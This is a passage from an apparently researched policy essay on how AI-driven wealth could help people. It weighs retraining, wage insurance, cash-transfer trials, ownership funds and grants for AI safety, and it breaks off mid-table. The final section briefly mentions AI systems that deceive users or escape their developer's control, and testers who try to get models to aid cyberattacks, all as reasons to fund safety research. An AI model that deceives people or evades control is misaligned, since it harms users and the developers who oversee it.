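That result is weaker evidence against retraining than it looks. People without access to the programme's training money could still pay for courses with other grants or their own money, and many did. The trial therefore measured the value of one more source of funding for training, which is likely smaller than the value of training itself. Thirty months is also short, since a student on a long course spends much of that time earning little.

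### Training with employers involved

Sectoral training has a better record. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of the best-known American programmes and found that they raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34% after training ended. The gains came mostly from better-paid jobs in better-paying industries, and less from more people having work. One of the programmes, WorkAdvance, was tested at four providers with 2,564 participants and cost between $5,000 and $7,000 per trainee. The New York provider, which taught computer support, got much larger gains than some of the others, so copying the format doesn't guarantee the result.

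Screening explains part of the difference between WorkAdvance's results and those of vouchers. WorkAdvance's providers turned away most applicants before the lottery, often because they lacked the basic skills for the course or seemed unlikely to finish. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers is still fair, since both groups had passed the same screening. But the comparison measures the training's effect only on people who pass, so a distributor that opened the course to every displaced worker should expect smaller gains.

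Year Up, another of the programmes, is well suited to a cost-benefit calculation because it is expensive and its trial was large. It gives low-income people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and a six-month internship, in fields such as computer support and financial operations. *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth* (Fein and Hamadyk, 2018) covered 2,544 young people and compared those who won a place by lottery with those who did not. The programme cost $28,290 per participant. Soon after it ended, those who had won a place were earning $1,895 more per quarter than those who had not, a gain of 53%.

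That is $7,580 a year, so the extra earnings cover the cost in about 3.7 years if they hold steady. Whether they cover it depends almost entirely on how long they last.

| What happens to the $7,580 gain | Total extra earnings | After subtracting $28,290 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same for six years | $45,480 | +$17,190 |
| Shrinks by a quarter every year | $30,320 | +$2,030 |
| Ends after two years | $15,160 | −$13,130 |

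The table ignores discounting and what participants could have earned during the programme year, both of which would make the totals somewhat worse. *Benefits that Last* (Fein and Dastrup, 2022) still found the gain in the trial seven years after the lottery. Employers paid more than half of the cost in return for the interns' work, so a donor would have needed to pay only around $12,000 per participant. The employers' willingness to pay is some evidence that the skills were worth teaching.

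### Two opposite verdicts on the same programme

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for a fund that helps people hurt by one economic change. It offered workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition long retraining, and extended benefits while they retrained. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about it.

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) matched participants with people from the same areas who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits and had similar backgrounds and past earnings. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than their matches. A companion analysis estimated the net cost to society at almost $54,000 per participant.

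*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) instead compared workers whose cases went to different examiners. Workers at a plant had to petition the Labor Department, where an examiner decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Some examiners approved more petitions than others, and the assignment of cases was close to random, so whether otherwise similar workers got help could depend on the examiner. In data on about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those who got help because their examiner was lenient gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but had earned about $50,000 more after ten years.

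One reason for the conflict is that matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. A person who signs up for two years of retraining may already know that nobody nearby wants their skills, while someone with the same age, pay and work history may be expecting a job offer from a former colleague. The first person would have earned less even without retraining, so a matched comparison makes the programme look less effective than it is. Another reason is that four years of follow-up include all of the cost of long training but only part of the benefit.

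Hyman's estimate is the more believable of the two, though strictly speaking it applies only to petitions on which examiners might disagree. Hyman also found that the trainees' yearly advantage shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

### Wage insurance

The same programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who lost their jobs shortly before turning 50 with people who lost them shortly after. The older group, who could claim the insurance, went back to work sooner and earned about $18,000 (roughly a quarter) more over four years. Most of the gain came from spending less time out of work. The paper estimates that the government recovered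 its costs through extra tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

A Canadian trial in the 1990s had less encouraging results. It offered more generous support, covering three-quarters of the drop in pay for up to two years for workers who found a full-time job within about six months. *Testing a Re-Employment Incentive for Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 1999) reports that the offer raised the share of workers who found a full-time job in that time by only about four percentage points, and that the effect soon faded.

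Much of this difference may come from the other support available to the two comparison groups. Americans just under 50 could get long retraining with extended benefits, which keeps people out of work for a year or more, so there was a lot of time out of work for wage insurance to prevent. The Canadians who weren't offered wage insurance had only ordinary benefits and were already looking for work. A distributor that offered wage insurance to workers without access to long retraining should probably expect a result closer to the Canadian one.

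Even then, a displaced worker who would have taken the $35,000 job anyway gets $5,000 towards a loss that job-search help doesn't make up for. This compensation may be the larger part of the benefit for a charity, which recovers no taxes when people go back to work.

### When one jobseeker's gain is another's loss

All these studies compare people who got help with people who did not. If a caseworker helps Anna get a job that Ben would otherwise have had, the comparison shows one extra job from the programme, although the number of people in work has not changed. If Ben is in the comparison group, the error is larger.

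*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a French trial that tested whether helping some jobseekers find work takes jobs from others. The trial used two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 areas who would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second chose who would get the offers. The researchers could then compare people who missed out in areas where many others were offered help with people in areas where nobody was. The jobseekers were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had struggled to find work for some time. Private agencies coached them and earned most of their fee only if the person found a lasting job and kept it.

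After eight months, people offered the agencies' help were more likely to have a lasting job than people in the same area who were not offered it. But part of the gap existed because those not offered help were doing worse than similar people in areas without the programme. This harm was greatest where jobs were scarce and where they competed mainly with other graduates. The advantage of those offered help had also faded by the later surveys, so the programme did little for employment overall.

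This changes the cost per job of the imaginary retraining course. After a year, 600 of its trainees had work, compared with 520 of the 1,000 applicants who lost the draw, so the course seemed to produce 80 extra jobs at $62,500 each. Suppose that 540 people in each group would have had work if the course had never run. Then the course put 60 more trainees in work but left 20 fewer of the other applicants with jobs, a net gain of 40 jobs at $125,000 each.

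The effect on other jobseekers should depend on the type of help. Job-search help mostly lets some people fill existing vacancies ahead of others. Training can do better if employers are short of people with the skill, because a new nurse may fill a post that would have stayed empty and also leaves a vacancy in her old occupation. But few of the American trials of training measured effects on other jobseekers, so their good results may overstate the overall benefit.

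### When AI may automate the next job too

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used records of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023. They matched each trainee with a worker who came from a job with similar exposure to AI but got only job-search help in the same year. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed jobs among the trainees included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

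Trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with. That gain is about 15% of what the average trainee had earned before, and about a quarter less than the gain for trainees from less exposed jobs. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29% less than the gain for exposed workers who chose more general training.

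In a revised version with data extended to 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimate the gain for exposed workers at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute most of it to workers moving into occupations that AI threatens less, and a smaller part to courses that teach skills for working with AI.

These figures are encouraging, but the design has the same weakness that made the matched study of trade assistance misleading. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and although chance plays some part, they can favour people who seem likely to succeed. The original analysis also included only people with earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three after. This excludes anyone who trained and then failed to find work, so the estimate measures how much better the trainees' jobs paid and cannot show whether training helped people get jobs. Nine months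 of follow-up is also too short to see whether the gain fades, as it did for the workers in Hyman's trade study.

It is also unclear whether the gain would last through a wave of layoffs. Hyman and colleagues found that training produced gains mainly in the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. They suggest that a certificate helps more when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. They note that Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), who pooled more than 200 evaluations from many countries, found some evidence of the opposite, that such programmes work better when unemployment is high. If Hyman and colleagues are right, retraining would work worst when AI had put the most people out of work. The French result also suggests this. A few office clerks can move into jobs that AI threatens less without much effect on anyone else, but a million of them would compete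 with one another and with the people already in those jobs, lowering wages there.

The most direct problem is that AI may automate the new occupation as well. Year Up's graduates have gone into computer support and financial operations, office work that language models can increasingly do. If automation ended the earnings gain after two years, the programme would lose about $13,000 per participant, as the table shows. Short, cheap courses are therefore safer than long ones. Training for work that needs physical presence is also safer, though better robots could automate that work too.

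Wage insurance and longer benefits can be offered without forecasting which occupations will last. But wage insurance doesn't help someone who can't find a job, and the extra search time from longer benefits helps only if there are jobs to find. If AI systems came to outperform people at nearly everything employers pay for, none of the five remedies would get people back to work, and only the income support they provide would still have value.

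For now, many exposed workers could probably cope with a job change. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scored occupations on traits that help people change jobs, such as savings and transferable skills. In the revised figures, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce are in occupations with above-average scores. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and have poor prospects of adapting. That number was 6.1 million in the January version, so it is sensitive to the method, but either group is small enough for a donor to consider helping. Targeting these workers also avoids having to prove whether AI caused a given job loss.

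### The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million

In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million to work on the economic effects of AI. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba divide this work into measuring what AI does to the economy, supporting workers and communities through the disruption, and developing new ways to share the gains. They don't say how the money will be split among them. The Foundation will make grants to non-profits and other organisations and run some programmes itself, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*.

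The plans for worker support cover most of the remedies above. Siddarth and Zaremba mention income during a job search, easier access to unemployment insurance, wider wage insurance, help presenting past experience to new employers, and routes into growing industries. They describe the evidence on traditional retraining as mixed, which is fair, and expect to need a broader set of measures. They also want to fund governments' ability to deliver these programmes and to give workers a say in how employers use AI.

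Although $250 million is a large sum for a charity, it is too little to support every worker who might lose a job to AI. Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, according to AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). Even if the number were a tenth of that, the money would come to $100 per lost job. At Year Up's full cost, it would pay for fewer than 9,000 places. Donors can do far more by using the money to find out which kinds of help deserve public funding than by trying to reach every worker who needs help.

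For the measurement part of the programme, Siddarth and Zaremba want better public data on employment, wages, job changes and the behaviour of firms, and up-to-date descriptions of the tasks in each job. They also want to know how much of the value AI creates goes to workers as wages, to customers as lower prices and to owners as profit. They plan to pay for evaluations of how AI can help people in poorer countries. Some of the gaps in the data are mundane. For example, only 22% of the training records that Hyman and colleagues used had complete occupation codes, because local boards could choose whether to report them. Paying agencies to record these codes would show far more clearly which retraining leads to jobs that last.

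Siddarth and Zaremba promise to evaluate rigorously whether people end up with better work, more stability, broader capabilities and more real choices. These are better tests of success than the number of certificates earned. Better work can be measured from earnings records, but there is no agreed measure of real choice, and a funder with several loosely defined aims can usually find one that improved. The post does not commit the Foundation to using randomised trials or comparison groups, or to publishing its measures before the results are in.

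Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026. In early November, the ten latest headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page included no announcement of a grant under the programme. The company OpenAI has separately offered $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, to 14 research and pilot projects on economic opportunity and social resilience. Results are due in 2027 (The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026)).

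The Foundation's clearest known effort to help workers is its support for RAISE US, a non-profit launched in June 2026 by two former state governors, Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb. AP lists the Foundation as an anchor partner alongside Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Bank of America. There appears to be no public information on how much the Foundation is contributing or whether the money comes out of the $250 million. RAISE US began with more than $500 million, which it plans to spend over three to four years while it raises more, and the participating states will share the cost of its pilots, PYMNTS reported.

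Its plans include several of the remedies with better evidence. It is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and most of the budget will go to pilots. It reportedly wants to test wage insurance and short-time compensation (The Next Web, 2026). Under short-time compensation, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of laying off some of its staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. It also wants states to pay training providers for job outcomes instead of enrolment, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Paying for outcomes is an improvement, but a provider can raise its placement rate by choosing applicants who would have found work anyway. The French agencies had a similar contract, and their clients' gains still came partly at other jobseekers' expense.

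RAISE US will measure its success by whether workers find and keep stable, well-paid jobs, according to The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job*. That count would include people who would have found such jobs anyway. If more people apply for wage insurance than a state can afford to cover, the state could choose among them by lottery and compare the later earnings of those who were and weren't chosen, using the records it already keeps for unemployment insurance. It could also vary the share of applicants it covers from county to county, as Crépon and colleagues did in France, to see whether the people it helps are taking jobs from other local job seekers.

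## Cash payments and ownership shares for everyone

Help for displaced workers requires identifying them, and most of it works only if they can find other jobs. A payment to everyone, by contrast, would reach graduates whom no firm hired as well as translators who lost their jobs, and it would still be worth something if nobody could find work. The drawback is that even an enormous sum comes to very little per person.

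### Income, dividends and shares

A universal basic income is a regular payment of the same amount to every person, or every adult, with no test of need and no requirement to work. Whoever runs the program sets the amount first and then has to raise the money every year.

A dividend, by contrast, comes from a fund that owns assets, usually shares and bonds, and pays out part of what they earn, so the amount people get depends on what the fund can afford. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, while Norway uses its much larger oil fund to support the government's budget. Dividends are not guaranteed. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut that year's payment roughly in half because the state was short of money.

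An ownership share gives people a claim on a company's future profits. Suppose everyone gets $500 of shares in AI companies today. If the companies become ten times as valuable, each person's shares will be worth $5,000, and a 4% annual payout will be $200. If AI is less successful than expected, the shares may be worth little, but fewer people will have lost their jobs to AI. The shares therefore act as a kind of insurance, as long as people keep them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs for very little.

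### Forty-nine dollars each

In the 2060 example, the company owes $488 billion a year in 2010 dollars. The payment per person depends on how many people share that total.

| Who shares the money | Number of people | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 billion | about $49 |
| As many people as now live in extreme poverty | 800 million | about $610 |
| Displaced workers, plus as many others included by mistake | 200 million | about $2,400 |
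| Displaced workers only | 100 million | about $4,900 |

A payment of $49 is a useful 10% rise for someone living on $500 a year, but less than half a day's pay for someone earning $30,000. The targeted payment of $4,900 would replace about a sixth of a $30,000 wage and more than cover the $3,000 a year that the call-centre worker in the earlier example lost.

Targeted payments can do more for displaced workers than a universal payment, even if the targeting is very inaccurate. If half the recipients had never lost a job, the other half would still get fifty times as much as they would from an equal split among everyone. Leaving out displaced workers is a more serious error than including people who never lost a job, because those left out get nothing.

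A larger windfall doesn't change this much. A company that earned 10% of world output in 2060 would owe about $4.8 trillion a year, or $485 per person. Paying everyone on earth $1,000 a month would cost about $120 trillion a year, roughly what the world economy produces today. Selling the OpenAI Foundation's entire stake at its value at the end of 2025 would give each American a one-time payment of about $490.

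The advantage of targeting shrinks as AI harms more people. If AI displaced five billion people, the targeted payment would be $98, which is only twice the universal payment and far less than a wage. The cost of checking who qualified could use up much of the difference between the two payments.

### A thousand dollars a month in two American states

The best American evidence on large monthly payments comes from the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, announced in 2016 that he wanted to fund such a study. He thought a basic income might become necessary as technology eliminated traditional jobs, CBS News reported.

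Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40. Of these, 1,000 were chosen by lottery to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 got $50 a month as a comparison group. The larger payment raised household income by about 40% from its pre-trial average of about $29,900.

According to figures revised in September 2025, recipients' income from other sources was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. The share of recipients working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower, and recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar paid out, the household's other income fell by 29 cents, leaving a net gain of 71 cents.

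Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality, although one hope for cash is that it lets people hold out for a better job. They could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients' periods without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to have started one. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

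These results are disappointing for a fund that wants to improve careers, but less so for one that wants to replace lost wages, because recipients spent most of the money on ordinary living costs, as people do with wages. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) notes that the first papers don't cover long-term results or any benefits to children.

The trial excluded households in which someone received federal disability payments or lived in subsidised housing, so the results may not apply to people who rely heavily on public support. The trial sites also passed laws so that recipients would not lose means-tested benefits because of the payments, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment programmes. Without such laws, a donor's cash could partly replace government benefits instead of adding to them.

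### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from the largest basic income trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 295 poor villages in rural Kenya to four groups. GiveDirectly, the charity whose cash programme GiveWell uses as a benchmark, made the payments. Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

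| Villages | What each adult gets |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $0.75 a day for twelve years |
| 80 | About $0.75 a day for two years |
| 71 | About $500 at the start |
| 100 | Nothing |

The main surveys took place about two years in, when adults in all three paid groups had received nearly the same amount, but only the twelve-year group expected much more. Any difference between that group and the two-year group should therefore come from the promise of future money.

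In the twelve-year villages, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their revenues after costs nearly doubled. Household consumption rose by about 5%, mostly through extra food, and fewer people reported depression. People spent fewer hours on paid farm work and more on their own businesses, and did not work less overall.

The two-year payments had much smaller effects on business. The lump sums did at least as well as the twelve-year promise, even though the promise is worth more than six times as much in total. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist at Georgetown University who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public (2023) that this was an impressive finding from a well-executed study.

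Banerjee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cost of starting a business. A shop needs stock before it can sell anything, and poor people struggle to save or borrow enough to buy it. A lump sum covers the cost at once. People expecting twelve years of payments have good reason to save, and they were far more likely to join savings clubs whose members take turns receiving the pooled money. With only two years of payments, the payments are nearly over by the time a family has saved enough. The lump sums did less for mental health than either kind of regular payment, perhaps because a family that has put all its money into a shop has none left for emergencies.

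The result suggests that a fund would do better to pay $490 to a different tenth of the population each year, in an order set by lottery, than to pay everyone $49 a year. The cost would be the same, and over ten years each person would get one payment large enough to start a small business in a poor country. People still waiting for their payment would form a comparison group.

It is still unclear whether the Kenyan gains will last. GiveDirectly reports that, in early results from a longer follow-up of its work in Kenya, recipients spend about 12% more than similar households. But most long-term evidence comes from programmes that attach conditions to the cash.

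### Neighbours and prices

If everyone in a village has more money, shopkeepers may charge more. Banerjee and colleagues detected no change in consumer prices, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one.

An earlier Kenyan trial measured prices much more closely. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-time gifts of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in 653 villages. It used two lotteries, as the French study of jobseekers did. The first decided whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in an area would get the money, and the second chose the villages.

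At the programme's peak, the payments equalled about 16% of the recipient villages' yearly output. Prices rose by 0.1% on average. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that received nothing were spending 13% more, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare capacity. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, so the owner could serve more people without hiring anyone or buying new equipment. A city where every flat already has a tenant has no spare housing, so landlords there could raise rents. Something similar may have happened to land prices in the basic income trial, where families' estimates of the value of their land rose by more than the cash they had received, although they had not acquired more land. Some of the increase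 came from new buildings and other improvements.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the longest-running payment to a whole population. Anyone who has lived there for at least a year qualifies (Equitable Growth, *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?*). The payment was $1,606 in 2019. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts the usual amount at around $2,000 per person and $3,900 per household.

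Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose employment closely matched Alaska's before the dividend began. They needed this comparison because no lottery decided which states would pay a dividend. If employment in Alaska and the mix diverged afterwards, the dividend was the likely cause. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

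This seems to conflict with the American trial, where recipients worked less. One reason is that the trial paid $12,000 a year, several times Alaska's dividend. Another is that a thousand people scattered across two states are too few to change the local economy, while a whole state spending its dividends creates jobs. Consistent with this, Jones and Marinescu found that employment fared better in industries that sell locally than in those that sell elsewhere. However, their evidence comes from a single state that was in the middle of an oil boom when the dividend began, and the mix of other states they compared it with may not capture that.

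### From pilots to a permanent, worldwide payment

A 25-year-old who gets $1,000 a month for three years still needs a career afterwards. If she expected the money for life, she might work much less, or spend years training for work she could not otherwise afford to enter. Alaska's dividend and the twelve-year payments in Kenya are closer to a permanent income, but both are far too small to live on in a rich country.

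The money in the Kenyan trials came from donors outside the area, so it added to local spending. A worldwide payment can't come from outside the area it covers. If a company gives up $488 billion, its shareholders have $488 billion less to spend or invest, so some of the gain in one economy is lost in another. A distributor should therefore not expect each dollar of a worldwide payment to produce $2.50 of activity. Moving money from rich shareholders to poor villages could still do a great deal of good.

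None of these studies took place in an economy with little paid work. The American trial's $1,000 a month came on top of wages and raised household income by 40%. If the wages disappeared, the same payment would leave the household with 40% of its old income. People might also react differently to not working if their neighbours were not working either. A government that had relied on taxing wages would have to find other revenue.

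A trial could get somewhat closer to those conditions. After a series of large plant closures, a funder could randomly select some of the affected towns and pay every adult in them for ten years. This would show how payments work when local jobs are scarce, though people could still move away to find work.

### Objections to spending it all on basic income

O'Keefe and colleagues think a basic income could do a lot of good and would avoid some of the oversight problems of more complicated programmes, but they give three reasons against spending a whole windfall on it.

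Critics argue first that some health programmes do more good per dollar than cash, citing GiveWell's estimates for deworming and malaria prevention. The gap has become much smaller since GiveWell raised its estimate of how much good cash does in 2024. Cash also lets people decide what they need, and a programme for one disease eventually runs out of people to treat.

The second problem is paying for public goods. Nobody will spend their $49 on an early-warning system for epidemics, because it would protect them whether they paid or not. In reply, O'Keefe and colleagues point to a proposal called Liberal Radicalism, in which people give small sums to projects and a central fund tops them up. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets only $100. The formula favors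 projects that many people value, so a fund could share out money and pay for public goods at the same time. But one person could exploit it by posing as a hundred, so it is hard to use without reliable proof of identity.

Their last reservation is that a universal payment is poorly targeted at the harms of AI. This is plainly true when 100 million people have lost their jobs and the other 9.9 billion get the same $49. But a universal payment reaches victims whom no fund could identify, and the objection gets weaker as AI displaces more people. A sensible compromise would be to target most of the money at people AI has harmed while displacement is limited, and extend payments to more people if it spreads.

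O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that basic income should be at most part of the plan. The arithmetic supports this, at least for rich countries, where people would hardly notice $49 a year.

### Spreading ownership beforehand

Cash payments redistribute money that a few owners have already earned. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, argues for acting earlier to prevent extreme inequality.

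Huang and Manning object to the Windfall Clause mainly because it takes effect only once a company has become extraordinarily powerful. Such a company might overturn, evade or ignore its promise. If machines did most of the work, the company's owners would also need fewer workers and have less reason to compromise with them. People with no work and no shares would then have little to bargain with. If people had shares earlier, they would have an income and some influence while the rules were still being written.

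Huang and Manning infer from historical examples that governments would probably step in before any company reached the windfall threshold. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue equal to just under 2% of US output at its peak in the 1970s, and the US government broke it up. Britain nationalised the East India Company. If Huang and Manning are right, the owners would be less able to escape their obligations than the main argument assumes.

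They also understate what the clause would raise. They write that a company with profits of 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of those profits, but the schedule requires it to give 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of the profits. The owners would still keep most of the money, so the mistake doesn't defeat the argument about power.

Only some of their proposals would spread ownership, such as encouraging AI companies to list on the stock market and strengthening the bargaining power of people whose labour goes into AI. A stock market listing helps only people who have savings to invest. Other proposals would spread access to the technology, for example through shared computing power, open-source models and internet connections for the more than one billion people who have none.

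Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary and see the two approaches as complementary. Using both makes sense because each has weaknesses. Shares given out today would miss children born later, could be in a company that loses to a rival, and would be worth too little to support someone who lost a job this year. Later payments can go to whoever turns out to need them, but they depend on a powerful company keeping its promise.

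### Wealth funds and the Windfall Trust

A fund that holds shares for everyone would avoid some of these problems, since nobody could sell their stake early and children born later could join. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a version called the Sovereign Automation Fund. It would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends to its members and give them votes they could not sell.

Buying the shares would be the hard part, because large stakes are extremely expensive and companies can resist a buyer. A company can use a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once one holder's stake passes a limit, sometimes as low as 10%. Alphabet's ownership structure makes it impossible to buy meaningful control at any price. A fund with large stakes in several rivals could also attract attention from competition authorities, and if the US government seized shares, it might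 have to pay for them.

A fund for the public wouldn't have to buy shares that were donated to it. The OpenAI Foundation could give such a fund some of its OpenAI shares, or the income from them. If OpenAI earned the $5 trillion in the 2060 example and paid it all out, the Foundation's 26% stake would bring in $1.3 trillion before tax and dilution. That is $130 a year for each of 10 billion people, compared with $49 from the clause.

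Other proposals rely on governments. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large American companies give shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to an American Equity Fund. The fund would also receive the revenue from a land tax, and would pay every adult citizen in cash and shares. If it kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies to consider if AI severely disrupts the economy. A donor could pay for the legal and economic work that such a fund would need.

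The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, works on this kind of preparation. It describes its work as research and policy advice rather than paying out money, unlike the trust of the same name that the 2020 report sketched for all living people. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents an organised collection of policy proposals for problems ranging from sudden job losses to a lasting decline in the need for human labour. The organisation argues that governments have no plan for large-scale job displacement, and it wants to help officials and national non-profits write one for each country.

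Work like this costs very little compared with paying people directly. If it helped one large government design a good dividend a few years sooner, it could be worth far more than handing out the same money as cash, but the benefit is much harder to measure. A funder could ask officials which proposals they used and what they had planned to do before reading them, though the officials might not remember accurately.

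## Safety research and protection against dangerous uses of AI

A distributor that worries about disasters such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that its developer can no longer control has to spend money before they happen. Most of that money goes to alignment research, independent testing or defences. Cash and retraining help people after AI has made them poorer, but they are no use against these disasters.

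Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. A group might look for a training method that stops a model from giving false answers under pressure, or for signs of deception in the model's internal workings. Independent testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as helping with a cyberattack, and tell the developer or a government what they found. Defensive projects limit the damage an attacker can do with any model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, cleaning indoor air or fixing flaws in hospital software.

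### From a grant to a lower risk

Suppose a donor gives a university group $1 million to find a way to stop models from deceiving their users. The money lowers the risk of a disaster only if the group does work it would not otherwise have done, finds a method that works and persuades a developer to use it. The method must then keep working in the finished product, and deception must be something that could actually lead to a disaster.

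The chain from donation to reduced harm can break early for mundane reasons, such as the closure of the organization managing the money. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund managed by the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded, Observer reported. The fund continued, and its grants are now announced by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The fund had raised more than $10 million from AI developers and philanthropies, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

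Lack of adoption is probably a more common reason for safety research to fail. Academics can rarely train the largest models, so they test their ideas on small ones. A developer may then find that the method fails on its own model, slows the model down or annoys customers. Even if one developer adopts the method, its rivals may not. A developer that trusts a new safeguard may also release a more capable system sooner, which offsets some of the gain in safety.

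Defences depend more on hospitals, health ministries and manufacturers than on AI companies. A better mask, for example, only helps if someone buys it and stores it where nurses can reach it.

### What funders are paying for

The OpenAI Foundation has by far the most money available for this work. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI resilience programme. The early OpenAI team thought that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, as Zaremba recalls in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The Foundation now treats alignment as one part of a larger problem, and the programme starts with four areas:

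- **Biology:** defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, air cleaning and early detection of outbreaks.
- **Cybersecurity:** help for important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves as well as large companies do.
- **Model safety:** independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research.
- **Young people:** independent research on how AI affects their relationships, learning and development.

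The grants that the programme was finalising by June 2026, about $130 million in total, are less than 0.1% of the Foundation's assets. The Foundation has not published how it will divide its $25 billion pledge between resilience and curing diseases. In late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's post as the programme's latest news. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board earlier that month, so it has at least one member who can judge the technical merits of such grants.

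The British government has committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use advanced models to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic will each add £100 million in credits for their models, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that these contributions are not cash. Credits can't pay for freezers or laboratory staff, and they cost the donor less than their list price if its computers would otherwise be idle.

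OpenAI also gives help in kind. In May 2026 it launched a programme that sponsors access to its life-sciences model for vetted outside developers (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that one partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is using the model to speed up work on vaccines, including one for a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine. For cyber-defence, OpenAI offers $1 million in grants (Grantable, *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*), and in February 2026 it promised a further $10 million in credits.

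Alignment research gets smaller sums. The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that typically makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund includes $7.5 million from OpenAI, which has promised not to take part in selecting projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them.

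### Putting a price on a disaster that never happens

Nobody can count the lives that a successful safety programme saved, so analysts work with an expected value, as in the earlier example of the engineered epidemic:

cost per expected life saved = cost ÷ (deaths in the disaster × fall in its probability)

Suppose a programme costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people by one in a million. It saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. If it lowers the chance by only one in a hundred million, it saves 80 lives, at $1.25 million each.

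The formula also works backwards, from a price per life to the fall in probability that would justify it.

| Fall in probability | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
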